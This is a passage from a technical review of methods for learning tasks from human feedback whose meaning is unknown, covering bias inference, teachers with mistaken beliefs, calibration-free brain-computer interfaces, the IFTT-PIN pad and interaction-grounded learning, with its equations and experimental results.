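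*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how far a few such assumptions can go. It starts with the example of a student who begins a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so it cannot account for people regularly underestimating how long things take. If the student keeps missing deadlines, a learner that uses this model will tend to infer that the student wants to miss them.

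They trained a neural network to imitate the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs moves, and the same training method can adjust the network, the rewards or both until the moves match the person's. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, because someone who plans perfectly for a goal behaves the same as someone who plans as badly as possible for the opposite goal. They therefore tested two additions. In one version, the learner was given the true rewards for some of the tasks, which amounts to calibration. The other version relied on the assumption that the person was close to optimal, so its network started as a good planner and then adapted to the person's behaviour.

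The demonstrators were simulated. Some were short-sighted, some put too much weight on immediate rewards, and others were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work. There was also an unbiased demonstrator, and each of the six types came in a version with random noise and one without. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards:

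| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator fits the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Same planner in every task, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Same planner in every task, and it is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner in every task, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theoretical limit in practice, because the rewards inferred by the learner with no further assumption earned about zero, as rewards chosen at random would have. Yet this learner was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and asked each learner to predict what the optimal demonstrator would do next, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a good planner. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that a learner has found the right goal.

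The positive results are more modest than the table suggests, because all five learners used the neural network, which plans only approximately. The researchers also tried replacing the network with an exact calculation that assumed an optimal demonstrator. It beat every learned planner on all six demonstrators without noise, including the five biased ones. But it did much worse with some noisy demonstrators, earning 8.7% in the worst cases, and averaged 71.9% overall. Learning the biases made the method more robust but somewhat less accurate. The experiment also involved no real people, whose biases probably vary from task to task.

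Rohin Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that knowing some of the rewards had helped much less than he expected. He had also come to think that the Boltzmann model is a fairly reasonable choice, because it makes better actions more likely without ruling any out.

A bias that the learner knows about can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person has to move near a dangerous hole, with two rewards of different sizes nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can infer nothing about the rewards from that move. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the danger. The learner can therefore infer more from the optimist's mistake than from the rational person's caution, provided it knows that the person is an optimist.

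### Teachers who believe something false

Teachers can also mislead a learner by being wrong about what happened. Lang and Forré work out when a learner can recover the teacher's values anyway. They suppose that the teacher cares about certain features of an outcome, and that the value of the outcome is a weighted sum of these features. The teacher's feedback is the same sum, but over the features that the teacher believes are there:

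$$\text{value}(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega\qquad\qquad \text{feedback}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here R_ω is how much the teacher likes feature ω, λ is how strongly the feature is actually present in outcome ξ, and ε is how strongly the teacher believes it is present after seeing observation o. The learner knows λ and ε and has to find R.

In one example, a child called Alice scores stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives 1 to a story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. The only weights that fit are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Two more stories are enough to find the other two weights.

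As a second example, suppose a reviewer gives working code 3 points and would take off 10 for a security flaw, but misses the flaw in one program and gives it 3. A learner that assumes the reviewer saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter. One that knows the reviewer missed it avoids this mistake but learns nothing about how much flaws matter. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, every weight for flaws fits the feedback equally well, including a large positive one, so the learner may end up rewarding flaws.

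One more program can resolve the ambiguity. If the reviewer spots the flaw in another working program and gives it −7, the learner can infer the weight of −10, even though the reviewer misses the flaw in the first program. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features the teacher believed were present in the examples. The teacher can therefore make some mistakes, as long as the learner knows what the teacher believed about each example.

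Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify a person's beliefs exactly, and propose a weaker requirement called belief model covering. A model covers the true one if, for any values the teacher might have, it contains values that produce the same feedback and score every outcome the same way. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback will score every outcome correctly. The learner can use different concepts from the teacher's, as long as they are rich enough to express the teacher's.

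However, richer concepts can bring back ambiguity. In another of their examples, a teacher watches a hand press a button in a two-by-two grid, but looks from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A learner that sees the whole grid could suppose that the teacher likes one arrangement and equally dislikes its mirror image. Since the teacher can't tell the two apart, the supposed like and dislike cancel out, and the feedback never contradicts this idea. The learner can rule it out only by assuming that mirror images are equally good.

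Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind today's chatbots, because these may already represent most human concepts. They did not test this. Feedback can show that a model is wrong if no values in it fit the data, but a good fit doesn't prove that the model covers what the teacher believed.

### Assumptions that could settle the matter

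Several kinds of assumption could supply what the data lack, and each can be false:

- The learner knows what some of the signals mean, or what the teacher wants in some of the tasks. This is the most direct solution, but it requires calibration or something like it.
- The teacher is reasonably good at the task and goes about similar tasks in the same way. This rules out the perverse teacher who always does the opposite of what they want. It is a poor assumption when the task is too hard for the teacher.
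- The learner knows what the teacher believes happened, or has a model that covers those beliefs and leaves no ambiguity.
- The teacher uses each signal consistently, and the list of possible tasks does not contain the opposite of the true one. This is close to what Grizou and colleagues assume.
- The signal depends on the verdict and not on the situation. The 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues also requires that it not depend on the action, which the 2022 paper allows. They consider the stricter version reasonable for someone who has their own words for praising or scolding a smart speaker, but not for raw brain recordings, in which each moment resembles the one before.
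- The learner has a baseline policy, a way of acting whose quality it roughly knows. Suppose one of three actions is right in each situation and the learner acts at random. It will hear one word a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. If it knows that random actions are usually wrong, the rarer word must mean "correct". At a junction with only two turnings, random choices are right half the time whichever way the teacher wants the robot to go, so this assumption can't help.

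## Inferring the task from how consistent the signals are

If a teacher means only one thing by each signal, the feedback will look more consistent to a learner that guesses the right task than to one that guesses wrong. Grizou and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. The learner starts with a list of possible tasks. For each task, it labels every signal "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the move that received it would have been right for that task. It then trains a separate classifier on each set of labels and favours the task whose labels fit the signals best.

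This avoids a search through every combination of task and meaning, as Grizou points out. Twenty-five possible tasks need only 25 classifiers.

### A maze shaped like a T

In the paper's introductory example, the learner is in a T-shaped maze of seven squares. It knows the goal is at one end of the top bar, but not which end. After each move it receives a signal, which in the paper is a point on a plane. To simplify, suppose the teacher wants the left end and uses only two signals, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect".

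| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is on the left | Label if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stem | A | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | B | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Left along the top | A | Correct | Incorrect |
| Right along the top | B | Incorrect | Correct |

If the goal is on the left, A always means "correct". If it is on the right, A means "correct" on the stem and "incorrect" along the top. A consistent teacher would not use A both ways, so the goal must be on the left.

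The learner needs moves from both parts of the maze to work this out. On the stem, both goals give the same labels, because up is correct either way, so moves there can teach the learner what A means but nothing about the goal. Along the top, the two goals give opposite labels, and both sets are perfectly consistent, which is the sign ambiguity again. One move up and one move left are enough here, because A follows both.

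### Scoring each task

Real signals vary. Nobody says a word in exactly the same way twice, and a brain recording consists of dozens of numbers, so the learner has to measure how consistent the signals are under each task. Grizou and colleagues use a leave-one-out score. For a given task, the learner sets aside one signal and fits a classifier to all the others, using that task's labels. It then calculates how probable the missing signal is, given the label that the task assigns to it. It does this for every signal and multiplies the results:

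$$P(D_M\mid\xi)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{l_c}\sum_{l}p(e_i\mid l_c,\theta_{-i})\;p(l_c\mid l,\theta_{-i})\;p(l\mid s_i,a_i,\xi)$$

Here D_M is the history of M moves and their signals, and θ₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every signal except the i-th. The last factor is the probability that the teacher's verdict on the move is l if the task is ξ. Grizou and colleagues set it to 0.9 for the correct verdict under that task and 0.1 for the other, to allow for some mistakes by the teacher. The middle factor is the probability that the classifier outputs the label l_c when the task's label is l, so a classifier that often confuses the two labels does little to raise a task's likelihood. The first factor is the probability of the signal itself, which the classifier models with a bell-shaped distribution for each label, each with its own centre and spread.

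Suppose the learner has made each of the four moves in the T-maze twice, and the teacher and the classifier make no mistakes. If the goal is on the left, all four signals labelled "correct" are A and all four labelled "incorrect" are B. Each signal can be predicted perfectly from the others with the same label, so the score is 1. If the goal is on the right, each label has two As and two Bs. Whichever signal the learner sets aside, only one of the other three with that label matches it, so each signal gets a probability of 1/3 and the score is (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600. Both goals would have scored 1 if all eight moves had been on the stem, or all along the top.

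A more obvious approach would be to choose the task and classifier that together make the signals most probable. Grizou and colleagues found two weaknesses in it. Neighbouring goals imply almost the same labels, so many tasks fit about equally well. The classifiers for different tasks also look much alike when the two kinds of signal overlap. In that case, averaging over all possible classifiers did not reliably identify the right task either.

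To decide when to stop, the learner compares each task ξ with every rival x:

$$W^{\xi}=\min_{x\neq\xi}\frac{P(D_M\mid\xi)}{P(D_M\mid\xi)+P(D_M\mid x)}$$

The learner accepts a task once W exceeds 0.9, meaning the task scores more than nine times as high as its closest rival. It then goes to the goal and waits for feedback on a new task. It treats the labels from the finished task as true, so every candidate for the next task starts with the same labelled signals and the learner decides much sooner. If the first decision was wrong, though, the learner carries some wrong labels forward.

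### Moves that settle both the task and the meaning

A learner that already knew what the signals meant would do best to move left and right along the top of the T, where the two goals call for different verdicts. A learner that doesn't know could do this forever without finding out which goal is right. Grizou and colleagues therefore made the planner look for moves after which the candidate tasks lead it to expect different signals, rather than different verdicts.

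After a few moves along the top, the learner expects A for another step left whichever goal it assumes. If the goal is on the left, the step is correct and A means "correct". If the goal is on the right, the step is incorrect and A means "incorrect". A step down the stem is incorrect for both goals, but the learner would expect B if the goal is on the left and A if it is on the right. The planner therefore sends the learner to the stem. After a few moves there, the learner knows what A means but not whether a step left is correct, so the planner sends it to the top.

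To calculate this, the learner picks 20 signals at random from its history. For every possible move, it works out how probable each of these signals would be under each task. It then calculates the variance of each signal's probability across the tasks, giving more weight to the most probable tasks, and adds up the variances. The learner treats the total as a reward and plans a route to the moves where it is highest. Once a task passes the threshold, the learner stops exploring and heads for the goal.

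In simulations with artificial signals, this planner identified the first task sooner than one that considered only which tasks were still possible. A learner that always moved toward the most likely goal rarely identified the task at all. Moving at random worked fairly well, because a learner that wanders around an open grid collects both kinds of evidence by chance. Grizou and colleagues expected the planner to have a larger advantage in a complicated maze but left testing this for later work.

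### Simulated signals and recorded brain signals

The main tests used the grid of 25 possible goals, where the learner could move in four directions or stay where it was. A program simulated the teacher, judging each move and then drawing a signal from a stock of "correct" or "incorrect" examples. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times and grouped the results by how separable the signals were, meaning how accurately a classifier trained on the true labels could tell them apart.

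The signals' separability mattered much more than their complexity. A learner that received 30 numbers per signal was only slightly slower than one that received two. When the signals were more than 90% separable, the learner completed over 30 tasks on average in 500 moves. When they were less than 60% separable, it could not decide on even the first task within 500 moves. Guessing between two labels is right half the time, so these signals carried very little information. The learner tended to remain undecided rather than choose wrongly, and it got the first task wrong only nine times in all the simulations with artificial signals.

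The researchers then replaced the artificial signals with recorded error-related potentials and compared their method with fixed classifiers trained on 200, 300 or 400 labelled signals. Every first task the new method identified was correct. The fixed classifiers were right 23% to 57% of the time when the signals were less than 90% separable, and about 75% of the time when they were more separable. The classifier trained on 200 signals had enough time left after calibration to identify about as many correct tasks in 500 moves as the new method did, but it also identified more wrong ones.

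The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because a calibrated classifier could also have kept learning during use. The signals were also recordings, so nobody was reacting to this learner's actions.

### Live brain control without calibration

Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, tested the idea on four people steering a cursor around the same kind of grid. The cursor moved every three seconds, and the person's error-related potentials served as the feedback. Each person did five runs, with a new target each time. The system found the right target in all 20 runs, after 85 moves on average (a little over four minutes), with a range of 47 to 157 moves. Earlier systems had needed 300 to 600 signals for calibration alone.

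This version measured consistency by how little the clouds of "correct" and "incorrect" signals overlapped under each task. The researchers later replaced it because it could fail by becoming overconfident. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, used the leave-one-out score with eight people, who each judged 500 moves over about 50 minutes. The target changed whenever the cursor settled on a square. The researchers also simulated standard calibration on the same brain signals:

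| Average per person | Live, without calibration | Simulated standard calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Signals used for calibration | 0 | 202 |
| Moves until the first target, including calibration | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets in 500 moves | 6.88 | 3.97 |
| Wrong targets in 500 moves | 1.50 | 0.10 |

After the first target, people needed only about 60 moves for each later target because the system already had a rough classifier. They reached more targets without calibration, but 12 of the 67 (about 18%) were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% in the simulation. Because of these errors, someone steering a wheelchair might prefer to calibrate first, even though it is slower.

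The results also varied widely between people. One person reached 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, while another reached two of each. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that the early classifiers were unstable, and that people may have been confused when the cursor moved to reduce the system's uncertainty instead of approaching the target. They also note that reaching more targets gives more chances to be wrong, but this can't explain why the proportion of errors differed.

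The system used some prior knowledge of what the signals meant. Brain signals have more power on average after an error than after a correct move, so the researchers multiplied each task's score by the ratio of the average power of its "incorrect" signals to that of its "correct" ones. If two tasks imply exactly opposite labels, this favours the one whose "incorrect" signals are stronger. The cursor could also indicate that it had reached the goal, an action that is correct on only one square and so distinguishes between opposite corners of the grid. Both additions help resolve the sign ambiguity, and the first relies on general knowledge about brains instead of a calibration session for each person.

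### How people solve the same problem

Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues (2014), in *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans*, gave people a similar problem. One player, the builder, had 12 toy bricks and had to assemble a structure that only the other player, the architect, had seen. The architect sat in a separate room, watched the builder's table on a screen, and could respond only by pressing ten unmarked buttons. Each button made a particular symbol appear on the builder's screen, but the architect did not know what the builder saw. The players had no chance to agree on a code beforehand, and the game ended when the builder declared the structure finished.

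Most participants thought they would never succeed, but they completed 13 of the 17 games analysed, in 18 minutes on average. Architects tried to use buttons for colours, sizes, positions and instructions, but successful pairs usually ended up with little more than "yes", "no" and "finished". Successful pairs shared an understanding of 3.6 signals on average, compared with 1.3 for the pairs that failed.

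Builders who offered one brick at a time succeeded in 13 of 14 games. The three who kept offering several at once all failed, probably because it was hard to tell what a signal referred to. The learner in the grid also has to choose moves that make the reply informative, which is the planner's job. The study was a small pilot, and builders chose their own strategies, so it can't show that offering one brick at a time caused the success.

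The algorithm assumes that each button's meaning stays fixed, but the human architects changed meanings during the game, sometimes because they noticed that the builder had understood a button differently. In some games, "yes" and "no" swapped places. In one game, the architect changed meanings repeatedly for four minutes, then pressed all ten buttons at once, apparently to ask for a fresh start, and from then on used only "yes" and "no". The builder did not fully understand this until the twelfth minute, but the pair finished the structure. The Flowers team, which developed the game, has since adapted it for artificial agents as the Architect-Builder Problem.

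### Learning with some signals already known

The architects and builders at least both expected someone guiding a partner to say "yes" and "no". The first algorithms in this line of work also relied on something the learner already understood. In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models*, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2011) gave the learner a few signs whose meanings it knew, and it learned the meanings of new ones while inferring the task. The teacher's way of giving feedback was also unknown and noisy, and the learner shortened its training by choosing informative situations. In 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed the need for known signs in experiments with spoken words.

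In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, the robot still starts with reward or feedback that it understands, but uses it to work out which action each of the teacher's gestures stands for. The architecture is called TICS, after its four parts, which deal with the task, the instructions, the contingency between situations and gestures, and shaping.

The robot keeps a set of action preferences for each situation and another for each gesture. Suppose the teacher makes a certain gesture, the robot picks up an object with its left hand, and the result is better than expected. The robot then raises its preference for that action by the same amount for both the situation and the gesture. When the teacher makes the gesture in an unfamiliar situation, the robot already prefers the right action. If the two sets of preferences disagree, the robot follows the one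 with the clearer preference, measured by the gap in probability between its top two actions.

The robot also counts how often it has seen each gesture in each situation and uses the most frequent one. The teacher therefore doesn't have to repeat gestures, and a single misread gesture has little effect. In simulation and on a real robot, the gestures sped up learning and reduced the number of signals the teacher had to give.

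TICS needs no list of possible tasks, because the robot can tell from the reward or the feedback whether it is doing the task correctly. This also means that TICS doesn't face the full bootstrapping problem, since the robot could learn the task without understanding any gesture. The gestures only speed up learning. The robot can misinterpret a gesture when two actions are equally good. If the teacher always points left at a junction where both routes are the same length, and the robot has learned to go right, it will start to take the gesture to mean "go right".

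### A PIN pad with private buttons

*IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci et al., 2024) reduces Grizou's method to its simplest form. The user thinks of a digit. The screen shows the digits 0 to 9, five in yellow and five in grey, above nine black buttons. The user privately decides which buttons mean "my digit is yellow" and which mean "my digit is grey", then presses one. The colours change, and the user presses again.

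Each time the user presses a button, the program records which button it was and the colour of each of the ten digits. If 4 was yellow the first time the user pressed the top-left button and grey the second time, the user cannot be entering a 4, because the button would have had two meanings. The program crosses off digits in this way until one is left. Once it knows the digit, it also knows which colour each pressed button stands for, so the next digit takes fewer presses. The program assumes that people make no mistakes, so it needs no probabilities.

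The choice of colours raises the same difficulty as the choice of moves in the T-maze. If 4 and 7 always had opposite colours, the program could not distinguish a user entering 4 from a user entering 7 with the meanings of the buttons swapped. If they always had the same colour, it could not tell 4 from 7 at all. The program therefore has to give them the same colour on some turns and different colours on others. McConkey and colleagues adapted the 2014 planner to choose the colours.

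In a study with 24 young adults, entering a four-digit PIN this way took 38 seconds on average three weeks after their first try, compared with 24 seconds using two buttons whose colours were visible. People entered about 4% of PINs incorrectly, but they rated the method well below average for usability.

The participants also tried to work out other people's PINs from videos. They decoded about one digit a minute when the buttons had visible colours and about one every eight minutes when the buttons did not. Most used a manual version of the algorithm, finding a button that the person had pressed more than once and looking for a digit that had the same colour each time.

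By the third week, most users had gone from nine buttons to two or three, presumably to save time. This is a little evidence on whether people want to choose their own signals, a question Grizou and colleagues had left open in 2014. McConkey and colleagues acknowledge that the everyday benefits remain unclear. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) had already extended the PIN pad from buttons to points on a map, sketches and spoken words. Grizou demonstrated it in a 2023 talk, *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning*, and argued that researchers had yet to explore this kind of learning fully.

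### When the list is incomplete or the meanings change

The algorithm only compares tasks with one another. If the teacher's real goal isn't on the list, the learner may still accept a wrong task that scores nine times as high as the others. This would do little harm if the chosen square were next to the real one, but the method has no built-in way to detect that none of its candidates fits. The list also has to be short enough for the learner to train a classifier for each task. Grizou and colleagues suggested that the learner could keep a changing sample of tasks instead, but their experiments used a fixed list of 25.

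The assumption that meanings stay fixed is just as important. Suppose the teacher in the T-maze wants the learner to go to the left end, and uses A for "correct" on the stem but swaps the two signals once the learner reaches the top. A step left then brings B and a step right brings A. A teacher who wanted the right end and used A for "correct" throughout would give the same feedback. The learner will therefore go confidently to the wrong end, and more feedback of the same kind will make it more confident.

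Gradual changes are easier to handle. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, the classifier used only the last 250 signals, so old ones dropped out. Grizou and colleagues tested it by switching suddenly between brain recordings of the same people from two experiments. If a classifier trained on the first recordings was still more than 70% accurate on the second, the system recovered and identified over 20 targets in the next 400 moves. They thought it might be better to start again after a more drastic change.

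Teachers' signals can also change because of what the learner does. Grizou and colleagues point out that people may adapt their signals if they believe a robot has misunderstood them, as the architects did, and that brain signals depend partly on how often the machine makes mistakes. In the live study, the proportion of wrong moves ranged from about 80% when the cursor was moving almost at random to under 10% when the system had nearly identified the target. Iturrate and colleagues found no substantial difference between the brain signals from this study and those from standard calibration, but they could compare them for only three people.

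The live system also assumed that each person kept the same target until the cursor had settled on a square. Iturrate and colleagues warn that switching targets earlier could greatly delay the decision and leave the system with badly labelled signals for later tasks. For people whose signals are hard to classify, they propose a compromise that starts with a few minutes of ordinary calibration and then switches to the consistency method, which keeps adapting.

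## Training a reward decoder and a policy together

Xie and colleagues proposed interaction-grounded learning in 2021. The learner searches for a policy and a reward decoder at the same time, and it identifies which signals are good by assuming that a simple policy, such as acting at random, usually fails. Unlike the consistency method, this approach needs no list of possible tasks.

The learner sees a situation x, called the context, and picks one of K actions. The teacher's verdict is a latent reward r, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if wrong. The learner receives only a feedback signal y. Each context is independent of the previous ones, so the learner never has to plan ahead.

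Among standard problems, the closest to interaction-grounded learning is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees the reward only for the action it chose. When learning to read handwritten digits, for example, a supervised learner sees the correct label for every picture, while a contextual bandit learner guesses a label and finds out whether the guess was right. In interaction-grounded learning, the learner guesses and gets back a signal, such as a gesture or another picture, without being told what it means.

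Good algorithms for contextual bandits already exist, so the learner only needs a way to turn the feedback y into a reward r. The reward decoder ψ does this by estimating the probability that the action was right.

### Beating a bad baseline

Choosing the policy and decoder that together produce the highest average decoded reward does not work, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal gives every policy a perfect score.

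Xie and colleagues instead maximise the gap between the decoded reward of the learner's policy π and that of a baseline policy π₀ that is known to be bad. Let V(π) be the proportion of the time that π is right, ψ₁ the decoder's average output after a right action, and ψ₀ its average output after a wrong one. If the signal depends only on the verdict, ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the same for every policy, so the average decoded reward of π is

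$$V(\pi)\,\psi_1+(1-V(\pi))\,\psi_0=\psi_0+V(\pi)(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

The same formula holds for the baseline. Subtracting one from the other removes the first ψ₀ and leaves

$$\text{gap}(\pi,\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)\big)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

The first factor is how much better the policy is than the baseline, and the second is how well the decoder separates right from wrong. A decoder that labels everything good has a separation of zero, so it no longer scores well.

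A reward decoder can rank policies correctly even when it is inaccurate. Suppose it outputs 0.8 on average after right actions and 0.3 after wrong ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time then has an average decoded reward of 0.6, and a baseline that is right 10% of the time has 0.35. The gap of 0.25 is half the true difference of 0.5. Every other policy's advantage over the baseline shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, though a weaker decoder requires more data.

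The gap is also positive when both factors are negative, as when a policy worse than the baseline is paired with a decoder that swaps good and bad. With ten actions, one of them right, a random baseline is right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder has a gap of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong with a fully inverted decoder has a gap of (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner picks the pair with the larger gap, which is the correct one. With two actions, both pairs have a gap of 0.5, so the learner can't choose between them.

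The number of actions matters only because it affects how often the baseline is right. If the teacher would accept six of the ten actions, random play is right 60% of the time. The correct pair then scores 0.4 and the inverted pair 0.6, so the learner will choose the worst possible policy. Two actions are enough if the designer knows the baseline is right only a fifth of the time, because the correct pair then scores 0.8 and the inverted pair 0.2.

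The 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues states the requirement as

$$\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_0)\big)(\psi^*_1-\psi^*_0)\;\ge\;V(\pi_0)+\eta$$

where π* and ψ* are the best policy and decoder available and η is a margin above zero. The right-hand side contains V(π₀) because no inverted pair can score more than that. The method therefore rests on three assumptions: the signal contains information about the verdict, it depends on nothing else, and the baseline is bad enough.

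### The algorithm and the digit experiment

The algorithm is called E2G, for Explore-Exploit Ground learning, and uses random play as its baseline. It repeats three steps:

1. Take one action at random and store the situation, the action and the signal.
2. Find the policy and decoder with the largest gap on all the random actions so far.
3. Follow that policy for a while, then go back to the first step.

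In the second step, the learner estimates how well a policy would have done, using actions that were chosen at random. With ten actions, the random choice matches the policy's choice a tenth of the time. The learner therefore multiplies the decoded reward by ten when the two match and ignores it when they don't. It then subtracts the baseline's decoded reward, which is the plain average over all the random actions.

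At first, the third step lasts for zero actions, because with little data an inverted pair can score higher by luck, and the learner would then consistently choose the wrong actions. The length of this warm-up grows with K²/η², and afterwards the learner follows the policy for gradually longer periods. A learner that knows how often random play succeeds can also check when to end the warm-up. With ten actions, no inverted pair can truly score above 0.1, so once the measured gap exceeds 0.1 by more than the sampling error, the decoder must be the right way round.

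Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is how much reward the learner loses over T turns compared with always following the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\psi^*_1-\psi^*_0}+\frac{K^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

The symbol Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The second term is the loss due to the warm-up. Because of the power 2/3, playing eight times as many turns only quadruples the first term, so the average loss per turn halves.

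They tested the idea on handwritten digits. The learner made 60,000 random guesses and received a picture of a 1 after each correct guess and a picture of a 0 after each wrong one. They compared it with two learners that had more information:

| What the learner receives | Accuracy over 16 runs |
|---|---|
| The correct label | 90.6% (± 1.0) |
| Whether its guess was right | 85.6% (± 4.5) |
| A picture of a 1 or a 0, with no explanation | 82.2% (± 4.3) |

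Not knowing what the pictures meant lowered the score by about three points, less than the typical variation between runs. Even full supervision reached only 90.6% because all three learners used simple linear models.

The gap has two peaks, one for the correct pair and a lower one for the inverted pair, and training by small improvements often ended at the lower one. Xie and colleagues therefore restarted training whenever the score stayed below a threshold. They also added a check that flips the decoder if it labels more than half of the signals from random play as good. This check relies directly on the assumption about random play, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the learner would have found the right peak without it.

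### Signals that contain the action

The derivation fails if the signal depends on the action as well as the verdict, because ψ₁ and ψ₀ then change from one policy to another. Xie and colleagues, who addressed this problem in 2022, give an example with ten numbered actions. A wrong action produces its own number as the signal, and a right action produces the next number up. A perfect policy then has a gap of zero with any decoder. But a policy that always takes action 1, paired with a decoder that treats signal 1 as approval, has a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the method would choose that policy instead.

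Their repair is to learn a separate decoder for each action. For a given action, the learner trains a predictor f, which estimates from the situation whether the action will be right, and a decoder ψ, which estimates from the signal whether it was right. The two should agree, but they would also agree if both always output zero. The learner therefore compares the real pairs of situations and signals with shuffled pairs, in which the signal comes from a different occasion when it took the same action. It looks for a predictor and decoder that go together in the real pairs and not in the shuffled ones. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The quantity it maximises is

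$$\mathbb E[f(x)\psi(y)]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\,\mathbb E[\psi(y)]=\rho(1-\rho)\,(f_1-f_0)(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

where ρ is how often the action is right, and the subscripts 1 and 0 again mark averages over the occasions when it was right and wrong.

In the example, action 1 produces signal 2 in situation 1 and signal 1 in the other nine. Suppose f picks out situation 1 and ψ picks out signal 2. Both output 1 in a tenth of the real pairs and in a hundredth of the shuffled pairs, so the score is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. The score is also 0.09 (0.9 − 0.81) if f picks out the other nine situations and ψ picks out signal 1, which is the same sign ambiguity as before.

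A second step, called symmetry breaking, settles this by using random play as a baseline. The learner calculates how often each decoder would call action 1 right during random play, which is 10% for the first decoder and 90% for the second. If the designer knows that action 1 is wrong more than half the time when chosen at random, the learner must keep the decoder if it has the first one and flip it if it has the second. The learner repeats this check for every action, replaces the stored signals with decoded rewards and runs an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm on the result.

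The designer can use a different baseline for each action. The baseline must choose that action reasonably often, and the designer must know whether the action is usually right or usually wrong when the baseline chooses it. The probability that the action is right must also depend on the situation. Otherwise no predictor could do better than a constant, and every decoder would score zero.

Learning each action separately takes more data. With ten actions, each decoder learns from only a tenth of the examples, and the amount of data that the proof requires grows with K³. The results on OpenML, a public collection of classification datasets, fit this. Xie and colleagues used datasets with three or more classes, none of them covering more than half the examples, and gave the learner a signal that contained the action and the verdict:

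| Average accuracy | All 271 datasets | The 83 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit, which sees the reward | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always the same answer | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer. The 2022 method reached 59% of the bandit's accuracy on average across all datasets, and 79% on the largest ones.

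They also simulated the number-guessing task with brain scans. The person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9, and the computer guesses the number from one scan and shows its guess. The feedback is a second scan, which mixes the brain's response to seeing the guess with its response to judging it. A simulator based on real scans generated 666 rounds, with 64 measurements for each event. The 2022 method guessed correctly 89% of the time with 1% noise, 77% with 5% and 64% with 10%. The 2021 method stayed at about 33%, which is chance. No real person reacted to the computer's guesses, and the simulation combined the two responses as a simple weighted average, which a real brain may not do.

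### Noisy signals

The digit experiment used perfectly reliable feedback. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, tested what happens when some of the pictures are misleading. They kept the assumption that the signal depends only on the verdict but turned it into the training objective, using mutual information I, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

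$$\min_\psi\; I(Y;\,X,A\mid R_\psi)-\beta\, I(X,A;\,R_\psi)$$

R_ψ is the decoded verdict, and β sets the weight of the second term. If the decoder is right, the signal should carry no more information about the situation or the action once we know the verdict, so the first term is zero. The second term favors decoders whose verdicts depend on the situation and the action, which excludes a decoder that always gives the same verdict.

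An inverted decoder scores exactly as well as the correct one, so Hu and colleagues also use a baseline to choose between them. They keep the version under which the policy that collected the data was right less than half the time.

Without noise, their method reached 81.6% accuracy on the digit task, and their run of E2G reached 82.2%. When they replaced 10% of the feedback pictures with others, such as a letter "t" or "f", or a digit that depended on the learner's guess, their method's accuracy fell to 65–74%, depending on the kind of noise, while E2G's fell to 15–25%. With 30% noise, their method reached 43–58%.

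E2G's collapse is larger than its theory predicts. Even if the decoder misread every replaced picture, it would still output 0.9 after right guesses and 0.1 after wrong ones, so the correct pair would score about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the inverted pair about 0.08. The objective therefore still clearly favours the correct pair, at least when the noise depends only on the verdict. The problem was probably in the training, which was already fragile without noise.

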